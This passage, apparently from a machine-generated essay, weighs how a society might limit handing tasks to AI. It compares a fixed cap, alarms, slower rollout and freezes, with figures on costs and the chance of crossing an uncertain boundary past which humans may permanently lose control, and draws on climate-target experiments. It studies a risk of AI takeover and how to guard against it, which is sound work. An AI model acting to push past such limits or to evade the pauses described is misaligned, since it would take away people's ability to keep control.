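The agency could instead stop handing over new tasks as soon as the alarm goes off, and train enough people to replace those who leave. The reversal would then still take 12 months, and the total would stay at 30. Suppose a full reversal is 30% as bad as the loss. It isn't worthwhile after one alarm, when the chance of danger is 17%, but it becomes worthwhile if a second independent alarm raises that chance to 46%. A freeze gives the agency time to look for the second alarm without making the reversal slower, though the agency forgoes the benefits of the tasks it would have handed over in the meantime.

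Hurlstone and colleagues note that the best way to reduce uncertainty about a threshold is to get closer to it, but by then it may be too late for emergency measures.

### A line, an alarm or a slower pace

The society in the earlier example could hand over 1,000 tasks. It hands over 100 a year, and each one saves it $10 million a year. Its advisers think the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between the 300th task and the 600th.

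The society could stop at 300 tasks, a limit fixed in advance, and would then need no alarm. On average, it would stop about 150 tasks too early, which would cost $1.5 billion a year. Some of those tasks might be medical examinations in which AI finds more disease, so stopping early could also leave more disease undetected. Stopping at 400 would bring in another $1 billion a year but would carry a one in three chance of crossing the boundary. That risk is worth taking only if the society values the loss at less than $3 billion a year. Both limits depend on the accuracy of the advisers' range.

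Stopping on an alarm could save many of those 150 tasks. But the alarm described above would give no warning in one case out of five, and the society would then cross the boundary. A false alarm would make it stop too early, wasting a year and losing some savings, but it could resume once it discovered the mistake. Missing the boundary is the worse error because humans may permanently lose control.

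Handing over tasks more slowly gives a society more time to respond to a warning. If the warning signs appear 100 tasks before the boundary, a society that hands over 100 tasks a year has one year to respond, while one that hands over 25 a year has four. A slower pace also helps if people need time to adapt, or if the effects of each task take years to appear.

But slowing down does not tell a society where to stop. A society that goes from 300 tasks to 350 over two years still has a 17% chance of crossing the boundary on the way. If only the number of tasks matters, it could get the savings sooner at the same risk by going quickly to 300, stopping there and running its tests. Slowing down is worth the cost when the society uses the time to learn something, for example by having staff work without AI for several months. Competition makes this difficult, since a company that slows down alone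 pays the whole cost while its competitors share in what it learns.

The society could combine these rules by going at full speed to 200 tasks, then slowing down to test, freezing if an alarm goes off, and stopping at 300 unless the tests show it can safely go further.

### Moving the line

The usual objection to preset lines is that people move them. The self-torturer is tempted to do this because, at his preset limit of 25, the case for going to 26 is as good as the case for every earlier step. Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that stopping at 26 would do him no harm. But the reason for going from 25 to 26 will still apply at 26, and competing companies can't count on anyone to stop at 27.

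Quinn's condition suggests that before people move a line, they should ask whether they have learned something they did not foresee when they drew it. A successful six-month trial without AI would count, but the prospect of profit from the next task would not, because every task was profitable. A government could write this into law by allowing the line to move only after such a trial and leaving the decision to people who don't profit from it.

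Lines can also move in the safer direction. In 2009, governments agreed in Copenhagen to aim for less than 2 °C of warming. A year later, in Cancún, they discussed 1.5 °C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 includes both figures. But Hurlstone and colleagues note that countries have pledged less than the collective goal requires, so a stricter line did not by itself produce enough action.

An intermediate line can show whether people will respect the final one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski and co-authors (2011), in which groups of six had to reach one target by the middle of a game and another by the end. The intermediate target modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. A society that plans to stop at 300 tasks could require a pause and a recovery test at 150. If companies and officials get round that pause, they will probably get round the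 line at 300 too, but there may still be time to enforce it differently.
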